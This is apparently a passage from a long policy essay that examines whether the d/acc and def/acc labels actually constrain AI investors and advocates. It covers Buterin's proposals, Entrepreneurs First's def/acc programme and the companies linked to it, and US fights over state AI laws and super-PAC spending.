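Alexander answered that he too wanted a bargain first, and accepted that the companies might fail to agree on a pause. But he didn't think the next step should be to pressure the better side to surrender. He argued that a country that fails to get a disarmament treaty shouldn't scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

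Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quoted this reply and offered a different comparison, in which some Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy later. A government that defeated the cartels would surely arrest the citizens too.

Pace's comparison is better in one important respect, because a country can own nuclear weapons for decades without firing them, while just building a superintelligence might kill everyone, whoever builds it. Alexander's case is strongest if somebody else will certainly build it anyway, because then the only question is who would do it more carefully. As in Carlsmith's game, the right choice depends largely on whether rivals would stop if you did.

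Others shared Buterin's worry about AI. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He added that his practical differences with Alexander were smaller than they looked, since Alexander still supported a global pause.

Buterin was less strict than the slogan. According to EconoTimes, he treated quitting and speaking out as one option for worried employees, who could also leave quietly or do work devoted entirely to social benefit.

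The essay is good evidence against the charge that d/acc is cover for faster AI development and deregulation, at least as it applies to Buterin. Arguing that "we must build it first in order to defend people" is the easiest way to turn a preference for defence into a reason for racing, and he rejected that argument even when someone he admired made it.

### Open weights

The same essay exposes him to a different objection from the safety side, because in it he expressed sympathy for laboratories, in China and elsewhere, that release models with open weights. These laboratories publish the numbers that make up a trained model, so anybody can run it and change it. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reported his reasons: published weights could reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and give more people defensive tools. He also doubted that the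 laboratories' plans to share their wealth would give people in other countries an enforceable claim to any of it.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander wrote that only open weights can make an AI truly the user's property, but that they also end "the possibility of gatekeeping" and let criminals use the model. Willison (2026) reported that Amodei had similar worries about cyber and biological attacks, and about authoritarian governments building stronger AI than America's. Anthropic nevertheless said it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

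Mowshowitz argued in *AI #179 Part 2* that a law can't both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks. A company can block a dangerous customer from a closed model or improve its filters, but it can't recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. In early December, after the US government and several large technology companies had urged a rapid switch to newer cryptography, Mowshowitz (2026) warned in *AI #197* that some new AI abilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models didn't have a large lead.

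Open weights would also undermine Buterin's regulatory proposals. He had thought developer liability could cope with open models because the most powerful ones would probably be closed. That assumption becomes less safe as open laboratories become more successful. The soft pause has a similar weakness because it doesn't cover consumer devices. If people had already downloaded a dangerous model small enough to run on their own computers, switching off the world's data centres would slow the creation of its successors but wouldn't stop anyone from using it.

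Buterin replies that closed laboratories are dangerous too, because they ask everyone else to trust them. MEXC reported his fear that AI safety could become indistinguishable from the belief that "our company/our country deserves to run the world". In the SURA essay he also considered how he would pursue safety if he were more worried about superintelligence and open weights. EconoTimes described one of his suggestions, a "transparent sandbox" that would physically divide a model's weights among several jurisdictions, making it harder for one organization to control the whole model. He also wanted cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. For the most dangerous models, this looks better than publishing them or keeping them secret, though governments that distrust each other would have to agree to host the pieces.

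### Whether the limits bind

Buterin's programme is strongest where it gives decisions to outsiders. Under liability, courts decide whether somebody has done harm, and under the soft pause, three international bodies decide whether the chips keep running. He didn't reserve either decision for builders or for people who call themselves d/acc, which is a large change from 2023.

Buterin's exclusions are less definite. He wants AI that works as a tool rather than a highly autonomous agent, which rules out some very profitable products. But an assistant that asks its user for permission once a day could fit either description, so an outsider would need a stricter definition to identify a violation.

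These essays don't mention any tempting project that Buterin refused because of d/acc. That is only weak evidence against him, since he doesn't run an AI company and people seldom publicize what they turn down.

It is harder to say whether Buterin's rules would hurt his own interests. Ethereum doesn't run on industrial AI chips, so switching them off would hurt him much less than OpenAI or Nvidia. Liability for hijacked equipment might affect him more, since it could reach people who run Ethereum's computers. He more clearly compromised his political position. In 2023 he wrote that he was "very uneasy" about slowing technology down. Thirteen months later he had designed a way to switch off nearly all of the world's AI computing power, because critics had persuaded him that building good things was not enough.

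This concession is genuine, but it applies only if liability is too weak, and Buterin didn't say what would convince him of that. In 2024 he lowered his estimate of the danger partly because AI seemed to be advancing more slowly than people expected. That reason no longer holds, since he wrote in November 2026 that AI had progressed from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis in two years. He still claimed only "medium confidence" in his views.

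### Buterin's limits or d/acc's

Buterin's short definition of d/acc is to build technologies that favour defence without handing more power to central authorities. It includes neither liability nor a pause. He called liability "naturally d/acc-friendly" because it pushes people everywhere to adopt defences, so it is arguably part of the doctrine. But he presented the soft pause as something he personally would support under certain conditions, and someone could reject it while still accepting the whole definition.

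Other people have adopted even less of what Buterin added. Clifford described defensive acceleration as "building better defensive technology", which leaves out decentralization and rules. Fifteen months after Buterin published his regulatory proposals, a16z crypto's notes for the Verdon debate described d/acc as accelerating more carefully. Buterin reports that some people who use the d/acc label say they focus on offence.

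He may have made this more likely by wanting a broad coalition. He was delighted that a d/acc day at Devcon, an Ethereum conference, got people from very different fields interested in each other's work. People who build air filters, secure chips and brain scanners can easily unite behind a preference for defence. Far fewer would stay if they had to support an international switch for AI chips, and d/acc has no membership rules that require them to.

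## How investors have used the label

Because d/acc has no membership rules, investors who adopt the label decide for themselves what it covers. The best-documented case is the def/acc programme that Matt Clifford ran at Entrepreneurs First (EF) in London in autumn 2024. EF published its terms, its advisers and the problems it wanted founders to work on. It doesn't seem to have published a list of the companies it funded through the programme, so it is largely unclear what the label covered in practice.

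### The spear and the shield

In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Clifford (2024) described def/acc as building technology to protect people from the biggest threats they face, including pandemics, cybercrime, nuclear war and powerful AI. He argued that people can respond to a dangerous technology by banning or regulating it, which he called "blunt the spear", or by building better defences, which he called "strengthen the shield". His own answer was to strengthen the shield, and he recommended essays by Buterin and Nielsen.

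Clifford didn't argue against regulation. He conceded that technology alone won't save us, and called better defensive technology "close to a free lunch" whatever one believes about regulation or popular movements. He argued that people should welcome a better vaccine whether they want strict rules or none. That is true, and it makes def/acc compatible with almost any view of regulation, but it also means that people can support def/acc without supporting any rule. Bostrom wanted people to slow dangerous technologies as well as speed up protective ones, whereas Clifford presented these as two options and chose to speed up protective ones.

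Vaccines involve almost no trade-off, but missile defence, Clifford's own opening example, involves a much larger one. He had been reading Annie Jacobsen's *Nuclear War: A Scenario*, and remarked that the book would end happily after a few pages if we had better missile defence. Nielsen gives missile defence as an example of a technology that might either raise or lower risk.

### What EF offered

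EF recruits individuals, usually before they have a company or even an idea. It paid them a stipend to cover 12 weeks of living expenses while they looked for a co-founder and something to build. In return, it got an option to invest $250,000 at the end. Half would buy 8 percent of the company, valuing it at about $1.56 million, and the other half would be invested through a most-favored-nation simple agreement for future equity (MFN SAFE).

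Under a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), the investor pays now and receives shares later, normally when the company next sells shares at a fixed price. MFN stands for "most favoured nation" and usually means that the investor can also have any better terms the company gives a later SAFE investor. If the next investors' SAFEs valued the company at $10 million, for example, EF's second $125,000 would buy about 1.25 percent. EF then spent another 12 weeks helping the founders prepare to raise more money.

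These were EF's standard terms for all its programmes. None of the terms depended on defensive work, so EF stood to make the same profit from equally valuable companies whether or not they protected people.

Clifford did promise some things that other EF founders didn't get. He would run the programme himself and advise every team, and he would consider a very small number of teams that were already building. He had also recruited well-known speakers and advisers:

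- Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn
- Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google
- Kate Bingham, who had chaired the UK's Vaccine Taskforce
- Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic
- Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND
- Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser to the UK government

This group knew a great deal about vaccines, security and AI. But Clifford didn't say that any of them could reject a project for being offensive rather than defensive, so going by the announcement, their role was only to help.

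Microsoft, the cohort's exclusive cloud partner, also offered the start-ups up to $350,000 in computing credits for training AI models and using existing ones such as GPT-4o. If each start-up could claim the full amount, the credits were worth more than EF's own investment. They are as useful to any other AI company as to one that detects outbreaks or fraud.

Clifford published five questions for founders to answer. He asked what technologies people need to prevent, detect or mitigate another pandemic, and what tools governments need when facing terrorists with much stronger cyber weapons. He also asked how to preserve "a shared sense of reality" when people are spreading falsehoods, how to preserve human agency in a world of powerful AI, and what technologies could make a world with "millions or billions of capable AI agents" go well.

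The pandemic question is fairly specific, though someone could still answer it with risky research on viruses. The question about agents is so broad that almost any company selling tools for AI agents could claim to be answering it. Its wording also presupposes that the agents will arrive, as Clifford did when he wrote that "powerful AI is coming". He stated no exclusions, so a founder reading the announcement could not tell whether EF would refuse to fund a weapon, a system for hacking enemy computers or a faster way to train AI.

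On his website, Clifford now describes def/acc more loosely, as a scheme he ran in 2024 to help people start businesses that would "make a future with powerful AI go well", an aim most AI companies would say they share.

### Clifford's work for government

Before taking up def/acc, Clifford led the design of the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute. In 2023 he took a sabbatical from EF to lead the preparations and negotiations for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park as the prime minister's representative. When he returned, he asked himself what he could do in the private sector to help AI turn out well, and he settled on def/acc.

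In the same year as the programme, the UK government asked Clifford to write a plan for how the country could benefit from AI, which became the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The prime minister published it in 2025 and appointed him as an adviser on AI, a post he held until that summer. Clifford was also the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has £1.4 billion to spend on ambitious research.

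In 2026 he joined Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside North America. According to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*, he planned to remain chair of ARIA, which a member of parliament called a "clear conflict of interest". His website now describes the ARIA role in the past tense.

Clifford's career shows that he had unusual influence over British AI policy before and after he launched def/acc, but not why he launched it or whether he would accept a binding constraint. The institute he helped to design tests AI models but isn't a regulator, so creating it didn't cost investors anything. He also wrote a plan about the benefits of AI, but that doesn't mean he opposes rules.

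### The companies

Before the programme's results were known, *AI Safety & Entrepreneurship*, a guide to jobs and funding for people worried about AI, predicted that the programme would lead to a wide variety of start-ups. According to the guide, some might reduce the risk of extinction, while others might make autonomous weapons or medical software, which generally wouldn't increase that risk but might not reduce it either.

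The closest thing to a public list of results is the catalogue from a later Entrepreneurs First demo day, where new companies present themselves to investors. Entrepreneurs First showed more than twenty companies there without marking which, if any, had come through def/acc. Many plainly had nothing to do with defence, such as an AI studio for video ads, a company making talking toys for children and one whose software answers messages for people who let out holiday homes.

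Five of the companies fit Clifford's themes or come from the right period. ChronosDx makes a chip that can detect tiny traces of disease in under 20 minutes. Parakeet Security protects AI systems that talk to people. HelmGuard AI introduced itself as "the first cybersecurity superintelligence platform". In September 2026, VCBacked's *Entrepreneurs First's Cyber Security Portfolio* recorded a $7.3 million funding round for HelmGuard, which by then was selling software for security, compliance and checking supplier risks.

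Mutable Tactics, which makes software for military drones, is the hardest to classify. A former British Army officer and a robotics researcher founded it in August 2024, just before the def/acc programme began. Martin (2026) explained in *Mutable Tactics closes pre-seed funding round to help military defence drones operate* that an operator today usually controls one drone at a time. The company's software turns a commander's instructions into actions each drone can carry out by itself, even after losing contact. One operator can then supervise several drones and take control of any of them.

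The fifth company, Callosum, makes software that spreads AI work across different kinds of chip. Entrepreneurs First (EF) says this greatly improves "cost, speed, and capability". Callosum's founders went through EF in 2024, according to EF's *Building Breakout Companies*, but EF also ran programmes outside the def/acc stream and hasn't publicly connected Callosum with that stream.

The table sorts these companies by two of the three readings of "differential". It leaves out the pace reading, which applies better to whole societies than to single start-ups. The verdicts are rough and apply to the products, whether or not the companies took part in def/acc.

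| Company | What it makes | Ratio reading | Zero-offence reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronosDx | A chip that detects disease | acceptable | very nearly acceptable |
| Parakeet Security | Security for voice AI | acceptable | probably acceptable |
| HelmGuard AI | Security and compliance software | acceptable | probably acceptable |
| Mutable Tactics | Software for teams of military drones | depends on who uses it | unacceptable |
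| Callosum | Software that makes AI cheaper and faster to run | unclear | unacceptable |

Mutable Tactics has a good claim to be a defensive company. It beat 75 other teams to win a Danish-Ukrainian competition for stopping enemy drones, and Ukraine is resisting an invasion. But Entrepreneurs First's *Mutable Tactics* also lists surveillance and reconnaissance among the product's uses, and an attacking army would want the same software. If each of an army's 100 trained operators can supervise five drones instead of one, the army can use 500 drones at once, for attack or defense. Who benefits therefore depends on export controls and the governments that buy the product, not on an investor's label.

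Callosum is a much clearer case of general acceleration. Cheaper computing helps drug researchers, malware writers and companies training more powerful AI. To qualify even under the ratio reading, Callosum would have to help defenders proportionally more than attackers, and nothing about its product suggests that it does.

Investors have nevertheless put far more money into Callosum than into the others. It raised $10.25 million and then, in August 2026, another $100 million, which AlbionVC's *Callosum raises $100m seed round to build the Intelligent Systems layer* called one of the largest seed rounds ever in Europe. Mutable Tactics raised $2.1 million in its pre-seed round. These companies are too few to establish a pattern, but the sums are what one would expect if the market pays more for general-purpose technology than for protection.

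Callosum is a striking example of the constraint claim only if it came through the def/acc programme, because the label would then have covered a company that speeds up AI in general. If it came through another EF programme, it is not evidence about def/acc. EF could settle this by naming Callosum's cohort.

There is no public record of Entrepreneurs First (EF) turning an applicant away from the programme because the idea was too useful for attack, though such refusals usually stay private. EF doesn't avoid military work in general. In EF's *New funding for Hadean*, its head of funds said that Hadean, a software company that works with the UK Ministry of Defence and the data company Palantir, could become the UK's "first defence unicorn", meaning a military start-up worth more than $1 billion. This openness counts against the strong version of the claim that the label is a cover, because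 a firm that publicly promotes its military investments has little need to give them a gentler name.

### What the founders would otherwise have done

The programme's effect depends on what the founders who joined it would have done without it. Judging by the rest of the demo day, many people who join EF would otherwise have built an AI product for advertising or sales. If def/acc led one of them to work on detecting disease instead, it did some good and added almost no safety risk, because that person would have founded a company anyway.

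But EF also recruited from the audience of 80,000 Hours, which includes many people who worry about AI and might otherwise have gone into safety research or government. When 80,000 Hours released its interview with Buterin, it told listeners that EF had extended the application deadline for people inspired by the conversation. Someone who would have been an average researcher might do more good by founding a company that sells excellent security software, but someone who would have written a strong law probably wouldn't.

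Nobody has published data that would show which group was larger, such as how many applicants came from the podcast or what unsuccessful applicants did next.

### Other funds

Several investors make similar arguments without using the def/acc name. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, runs the Safe AI Fund. He wrote in *Accelerating Safely* that whether to accelerate "is no longer the question" and asked instead, "Can we accelerate safely?" By the time he began choosing companies to fund, he had therefore ruled out slowing down.

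Unlike Clifford, Ralston stated an exclusion. According to a summary of TechCrunch's *Former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston launches new AI 'safety' fund*, he wouldn't back fully autonomous weapons. An outsider could catch an obvious violation of this rule, but the word "fully" leaves a lot of room. Mutable Tactics could still qualify, since its officers set the limits and can step in. Ralston was looking for companies whose main aim was safe AI as he had "(very broadly)" defined it, and one of his examples was a tool for business negotiations. It is hard to call such a tool protection, since it helps its owner get a better deal from somebody else.

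Seldon Labs runs a for-profit accelerator for companies that make AI more secure or check that it works as promised. Companies from its first group have won contracts with AI developers including xAI and Anthropic. Even if most investors don't fund technology for restraining AI, Seldon's call for a second group included controls on computing power, which a government would need for anything like Buterin's soft pause.

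Selling safety products to AI developers can also speed up the release of new models. Suppose a developer would need three months to make a new model secure by itself, and a start-up's product cuts that to one. The public gets a more secure model, but two months sooner. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much safer the model is and what society would have done with the two months. Someone who accepts the ratio reading could easily approve of the product, while a critic who thinks institutions are the bottleneck could reasonably object to it.

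Other funds describe themselves in terms too general to test. *AI Safety and Entrepreneurship*, another version of the guide that discussed EF, quotes Lionheart Ventures as investing in "the wise development of transformative technologies". Juniper Ventures backs companies working to make AI "safe, secure and beneficial". These may be excellent funds, but any investor could claim the same aims, so an outsider couldn't use either phrase to show that the fund had failed to do what it said.

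The d/acc label is most common among people who work on Ethereum. The Balvi fund's portfolio is the easiest to defend, because its work on air quality, vaccines and testing nearly satisfies even the zero-offence reading. Gitcoin, a scheme that Buterin once advised, has tried to organize the wider field. *d/acc Market Map* (Owocki, 2026) arranges the field on two scales, from physical to digital technology and from helping people survive to helping them thrive.

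Buterin had added the "thrive" category himself in *d/acc*. He argued that the same science often serves both purposes, as when solar panels and batteries supply cheap energy and provide power if the grid fails. He is right about solar panels, but once helping people thrive counts, investors can fit almost any useful invention under the label.

Owocki, of Gitcoin, supports d/acc and considers it one of the most important ideas about technology, but he has raised a concern close to the critics' charge. In *The d/acc Ecosystem*, published in April 2026, he wrote that nobody had checked which projects live up to their defensive claims and which are "acceleration wearing a defensive mask".

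His remedy starts with two sentences about each project, explaining what attack it defends against and how the defence works. ChronosDx could write them easily, but Callosum would struggle. Funders would then ask whether the product works, whether it can support itself, and whether it would still be defensive if it succeeded.

A defensive tool can also help attackers. Owocki's example is a system that detects AI-generated videos. A forger with access to the detector can run each fake through it, keep the ones that pass and train a better forgery model on them. A company could reduce the danger by limiting who can use the detector and how often, but a funder would have to ask for those limits before investing.

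Owocki also has a stake in the answer. He thinks one organization, which he describes in terms that sound very much like Gitcoin, should coordinate the vetting and the funding. He also thinks the Ethereum community should pay for most of it because d/acc's success would make Ethereum more valuable. An evaluator who benefits when the field grows may be slow to exclude projects. Still, his questions are good, and an investor could publish the answers without anyone's permission.

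### People who say "offence"

Some people use the d/acc label without claiming to put defence first. Buterin complained that they gave their focus as "OFFENSE". They differ from the more moderate enthusiasts for decentralized AI, who merely neglect defence.

His remark confirms that the label doesn't constrain everyone who uses it, since its inventor can only complain. It is less useful as evidence that the label serves as cover, because he didn't say how many such people there are or whether any of them control much money, and someone who announces an interest in offence isn't disguising it. A fund that calls general AI investments defensive would be a much better example of what the critics have in mind, and the moderate group is more likely to include one.

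### The investors' reply

Investors can reply that defence is short of money and that companies are a good way to fund it. *AI Security Hackathon*, Entrepreneurs First's announcement of a 12-hour event it ran with the training organization BlueDot Impact, puts this as a formula: "Impact = magnitude * direction". The hosts thought that people in AI safety concentrate on whether their work does good (direction) and neglect how much of it they do (magnitude). Start-ups supply magnitude by attracting talent and capital. The hosts added that existing AI security organizations weren't growing fast enough to employ everyone who wanted to join.

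The formula also shows how a company's growth can increase harm. A small charity with a direction of 0.9 and a magnitude of 1 would have an impact of 0.9, while a start-up with a direction of 0.3 and a magnitude of 10 would have an impact of 3. If the start-up's customers then pulled its direction down to −0.1, its impact would fall to −1, and each new employee would add to the harm. EF and BlueDot acknowledged that the profit motive might turn a company's direction negative, and said the hackathon was meant to keep it positive. A day of advice can help founders choose a good direction, but it can't ensure that they keep to it over the next ten years.

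Ideas at the hackathon had to contribute to AI safety or security and also be "venture scalable", meaning able to grow large enough to cover an investor's losses on companies that fail. The second condition restricts ideas much more than the word "defensive" does. It rules out many of the public goods that Nielsen thought markets neglect, however much protection they would give. Buterin wrote that minimizing central points of control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models", and that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, are proprietary. He thought this reduced public trust in them and encouraged rivalry over who would win an industry. He proposed grants for open work, while Owocki wants a mixture of grants and investment.

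Venture capital can pay for the profitable part of defence, including much of computer security, but somebody else has to pay for the rest. A fund that backs only disease detectors is still doing something useful, even if it never pays for clean air in schools, so this limit doesn't make def/acc investing a sham.

Investors can also say that a fund is free to specialize. A company that makes smoke alarms has no duty to campaign for stricter building codes, and nobody accuses it of opposing them. This argument fits Clifford, whose essay treated regulation as a separate question and who had just spent a year helping a government prepare for dangerous AI. It is much less convincing from an investor who also pays for political campaigns against AI rules.

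Def/acc investors may simply specialize in defence, so they need not be hostile to regulation. But specialization doesn't show that the label constrains what they fund, because a fund that specializes in defence hasn't promised to give anything up. Such a fund deserves credit for the protection its companies provide, which people can judge product by product. To earn credit for restraint as well, it would have to say in advance what it won't fund and let outsiders see which companies it chose.

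## How policy advocates use defence and resilience in arguments about regulation

An investor can fund defence and leave politics alone, but Marc Andreessen hasn't. He is a donor to Leading the Future, a political group that has spent millions of dollars against a politician who wrote an AI safety law. Since Andreessen never promised to put defence first, his donations are poor evidence about people who did. Anyone testing the regulation claim, that people who use the d/acc label tend to oppose rules on AI, has to keep three groups apart:

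- Some people use the label itself, as Buterin and Clifford do.
- Some make a similar argument under the name of resilience, which means society's capacity to withstand and recover from harmful uses of AI. They include OpenAI's policy staff and several academics.
- Some oppose AI rules without appealing to defence at all, usually because they think the rules cost too much or the wrong government is making them.

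Critics of d/acc are blaming the wrong idea if most opposition to regulation comes from people who never mention defence. If most of it comes from people who talk about resilience, the critics have a case against the resilience argument, but not against the d/acc label.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 called for safety tests and liability for models above its cost thresholds, as well as outside audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster for researchers, according to a post on jeanne-s's personal website. OpenAI opposed the bill and lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, which he did in 2024. The company argued that the federal government should regulate AI, and that the bill would create legal uncertainty and endanger innovation.

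Many other opponents argued that the bill threatened open-source AI because the prospect of liability might persuade developers to keep their models private. Buterin rejected this objection, although one would expect a supporter of d/acc to share it, since published models spread power widely. He wrote in *d/acc* that the cost thresholds limited the bill to the most powerful models, and that even Llama 3, Meta's large open model, was probably below them.

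His own complaint was that the bill was "overfitted to the present-day situation", as DeepSeek's $6 million model had soon shown. Developers were also starting to spend more on inference (the computing a finished model does to answer a question), which a threshold based on training cost ignores. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by two thirds each year. If a model costs $100 million to train today, right at the bill's threshold, an equally dangerous one will cost $33 million next year and about $6 million after two and a half years.

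This argument supports choosing a better threshold much more strongly than it supports having none. Legislators could define dangerous models by what they can do, as OpenAI and Anthropic both now recommend. That would be harder to apply than a spending threshold, which anyone can check against an invoice, because someone would have to test the models and judge the results. Buterin also thought that most regulation is overfitted in this way, and someone who wanted no rules at all could use that argument against almost any bill.

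Buterin did not use defensive accelerationism to argue against regulation. His January 2025 essay proposed liability, which SB 1047 had included, and a soft pause far more drastic than anything in that bill. The essay can't have helped to defeat SB 1047, because he published it after the veto.

### Overriding the states

After the veto, states passed other AI safety laws. California enacted SB 53 in 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act. Opponents could fight such laws one legislature at a time or try to end every state's power to regulate AI at once.

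They began with the simplest version, a moratorium on state laws with no federal law to replace them. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment (a foreign policy think tank), calls this "empty" preemption in *Failing the Future*. The attempt failed, and Amodei was among those who publicly opposed it, as Parekh notes. The table shows the main moves that followed. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes all of them except the June draft.

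| Date | Measure | What it would do to state laws |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Have the Justice Department challenge them, and deny some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones |
| March 2026 | White House framework for legislation | Replace them with a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| June 2026 | Draft by Obernolte and Trahan | Freeze those on AI development for three years |
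| July 2026 | Proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission | Treat them as void where they conflict with a federal scheme |
| November 2026 | Trahan's plan for the FRONTIER Act | Keep those that are stricter than the federal law |

The legal authority for the executive order and the commission's proposal is disputed. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither a president nor an agency can nullify a state law. At the end of November, it was unclear whether a court would rule on the question before Congress passed a statute.

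States can weaken their AI laws without any court ruling, as Colorado did. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have contributed, but Colorado's legislators had amended the act before, so the federal government probably wasn't solely responsible.

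The White House mostly justified preemption by citing the burden of complying with many different state laws. Leicht reports that the framework's author promoted it as a way to stop "a growing patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes". A company can want to avoid that burden regardless of its views on defence.

The June draft combined the arguments. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have had to undergo audits twice a year in return for the three-year freeze. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) adds that the draft would have extended a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats until 2035. This is a typical resilience measure, because it helps defenders warn each other and requires little from AI developers.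 Critics could reasonably have called the draft defence as cover if it had paired the freeze only with information sharing, but the audits were a real demand on the largest companies. House Democrats still rejected the draft within hours.

The FRONTIER Act, from the same two sponsors, is narrower. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, make rules for the people and businesses that use AI, and apply their general laws.

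Trahan's November plan leaves states more power, through what Trahan calls "floor preemption". If Congress required one audit a year and New York required two, developers would have to follow New York's rule. Under a federal ceiling, they would need only one. Floor preemption is harder to apply when a state law is stricter in one way and looser in another. If New York required an audit only every two years but made developers publish the results, somebody would have to decide whether its law was more protective than the federal one.

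### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super-PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, name Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale among its donors. Through a subsidiary, the group spent $7.6 million against the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the New York state assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act and was its main sponsor.

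The group says it supports AI regulation but thinks Congress should take the lead. OpenAI had said much the same about SB 1047. Someone who wants strong rules can sincerely prefer national ones, but they have little reason to spend $7.6 million to keep Bores, who wrote a safety law, out of Congress. The group might answer that Bores writes bad laws, but Leicht, who is sympathetic to the technology industry, thought his proposals were well within what many people in the industry find acceptable.

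Political groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million supporting Bores, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, as Strauss (2026) reported in *'Mensch of Manhattan' Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler's seat*. It is hard to know how much the attacks mattered, because Bores's backers had committed nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, and CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026) shows that voters had several other candidates.

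Leicht predicted before the vote that people would dispute the effect of the money even if Bores lost, and he thought this would defeat the purpose of spending it. Leading the Future hoped to copy Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super-PAC that beat a few candidates so visibly that other members of Congress became afraid to cross the industry, but a disputed victory would frighten fewer politicians. The attacks had also brought Bores publicity and donations, so a moderate politician might decide that fighting the industry was a good way to get both.

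The group's argument, as Brown and colleagues report it, is about Congress and the states. It is good evidence that some very rich people in AI want to discourage regulation, but it isn't evidence that the idea of defence helps them do it. To show that, a critic would have to find the same people promoting defence or resilience while paying for the campaign.

### OpenAI's blueprint

*Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Brockman is the biggest donor to Leading the Future and that people consider Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, a force behind it. In April 2026, two months before Bores's primary, OpenAI's global affairs team published a 13-page blueprint called *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*.

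OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* summarizes the blueprint. Eleven of the ideas are about the economy, including a national fund that would give every citizen a share in AI's growth, taxes that fall more on capital, and faster expansion of the electricity grid. The other nine come under the heading of building a resilient society and vary widely in what they would require of OpenAI.

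Some of the proposals are defences of the kind Buterin wanted, such as tools to detect the misuse of AI in biology and computer security. Under another, governments and companies would agree in advance how to limit the harm from a dangerous AI system. Others are rules for developers. A small number of highly capable models would need audits before and after release, and companies would share information with the authorities about failures, misuse and near misses.

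OpenAI's blueprint is far from a demand for deregulation, but it commits the company to very little. Its announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". Audits would be required only in a future for which governments should "prepare". Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, told Goldman that senators had heard nearly all of these ideas in 2023 and 2024, and that the difficulty was building mechanisms to carry them out.

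The blueprint also resembles SB 1047, the bill that OpenAI had helped to defeat. As jeanne-s points out, SB 1047 included audits and incident reports two years earlier. OpenAI's position could still be consistent, because it had said all along that it wanted federal rules, and the blueprint was aimed mainly at federal policymakers. But SB 1047 would also have protected whistleblowers, which none of the blueprint's 20 headline ideas does.

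Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, called the blueprint "a real improvement" on OpenAI's earlier documents and liked its ideas about audits and incident reports. He hoped the company would now stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing", citing the campaign against Bores.

Free-market advocates attacked the blueprint for the opposite reason. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), which opposes most regulation, objected that OpenAI's framework would "welcome vast new government powers" (CEI, 2026). CEI's *Welcome to the Machine* argued that partnerships between government and business tend to produce a few dominant firms. *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in Tech Policy Press, raised a similar suspicion, asking whether audits would create a barrier that only companies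 as rich as OpenAI could overcome.

CEI's hostility to the blueprint is useful evidence that resilience isn't just a polite name for deregulation. If it were, people who openly want deregulation should have welcomed the blueprint, or at least left it alone. The worry about a moat is also fair.

### Leicht's fig leaf

On the day OpenAI published the blueprint, Goldman quoted Leicht calling it "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Leicht was talking about resilience, but the criticism is almost identical to the charge against d/acc.

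He was less certain in *Failing the Future*. The hopeful reading was that OpenAI had learned that politicians would stop AI unless somebody dealt with its real dangers, but he thought the blueprint was more likely a "fig leaf". It would calm employees who were worried about AI but too far from the company's lobbying to notice the contradiction, and persuade policymakers for a while that OpenAI wasn't against everything.

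Leicht describes a series of retreats by accelerationists and calls it a stalling game. They first asked for a moratorium on state laws, then for narrow exemptions. Next they said that a national framework existed, and then they had to write one. By spring 2026 they were "advocating-but-not-really" for sweeping changes to society. The retreats alone don't prove that they were stalling, because people who are slowly changing their minds also move one step at a time. Accelerationists' spending is better evidence, and in April 2026 they were still funding the campaign against Bores.

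Leicht wants accelerationism to survive, and his main complaint is that stalling prevents its supporters from shaping the laws that will eventually pass. A lobbyist who has spent years telling legislators that AI needs no new law can't easily ask them for one that protects hospitals from AI-enabled hackers, because he would be admitting the danger. When a disaster or an election finally makes Congress act, other people will have written the bills that are ready for a vote. Leicht expects widely available models to take about nine months to match the best ones, and after Mythos he thought serious misuse before the 2028 election was quite plausible.

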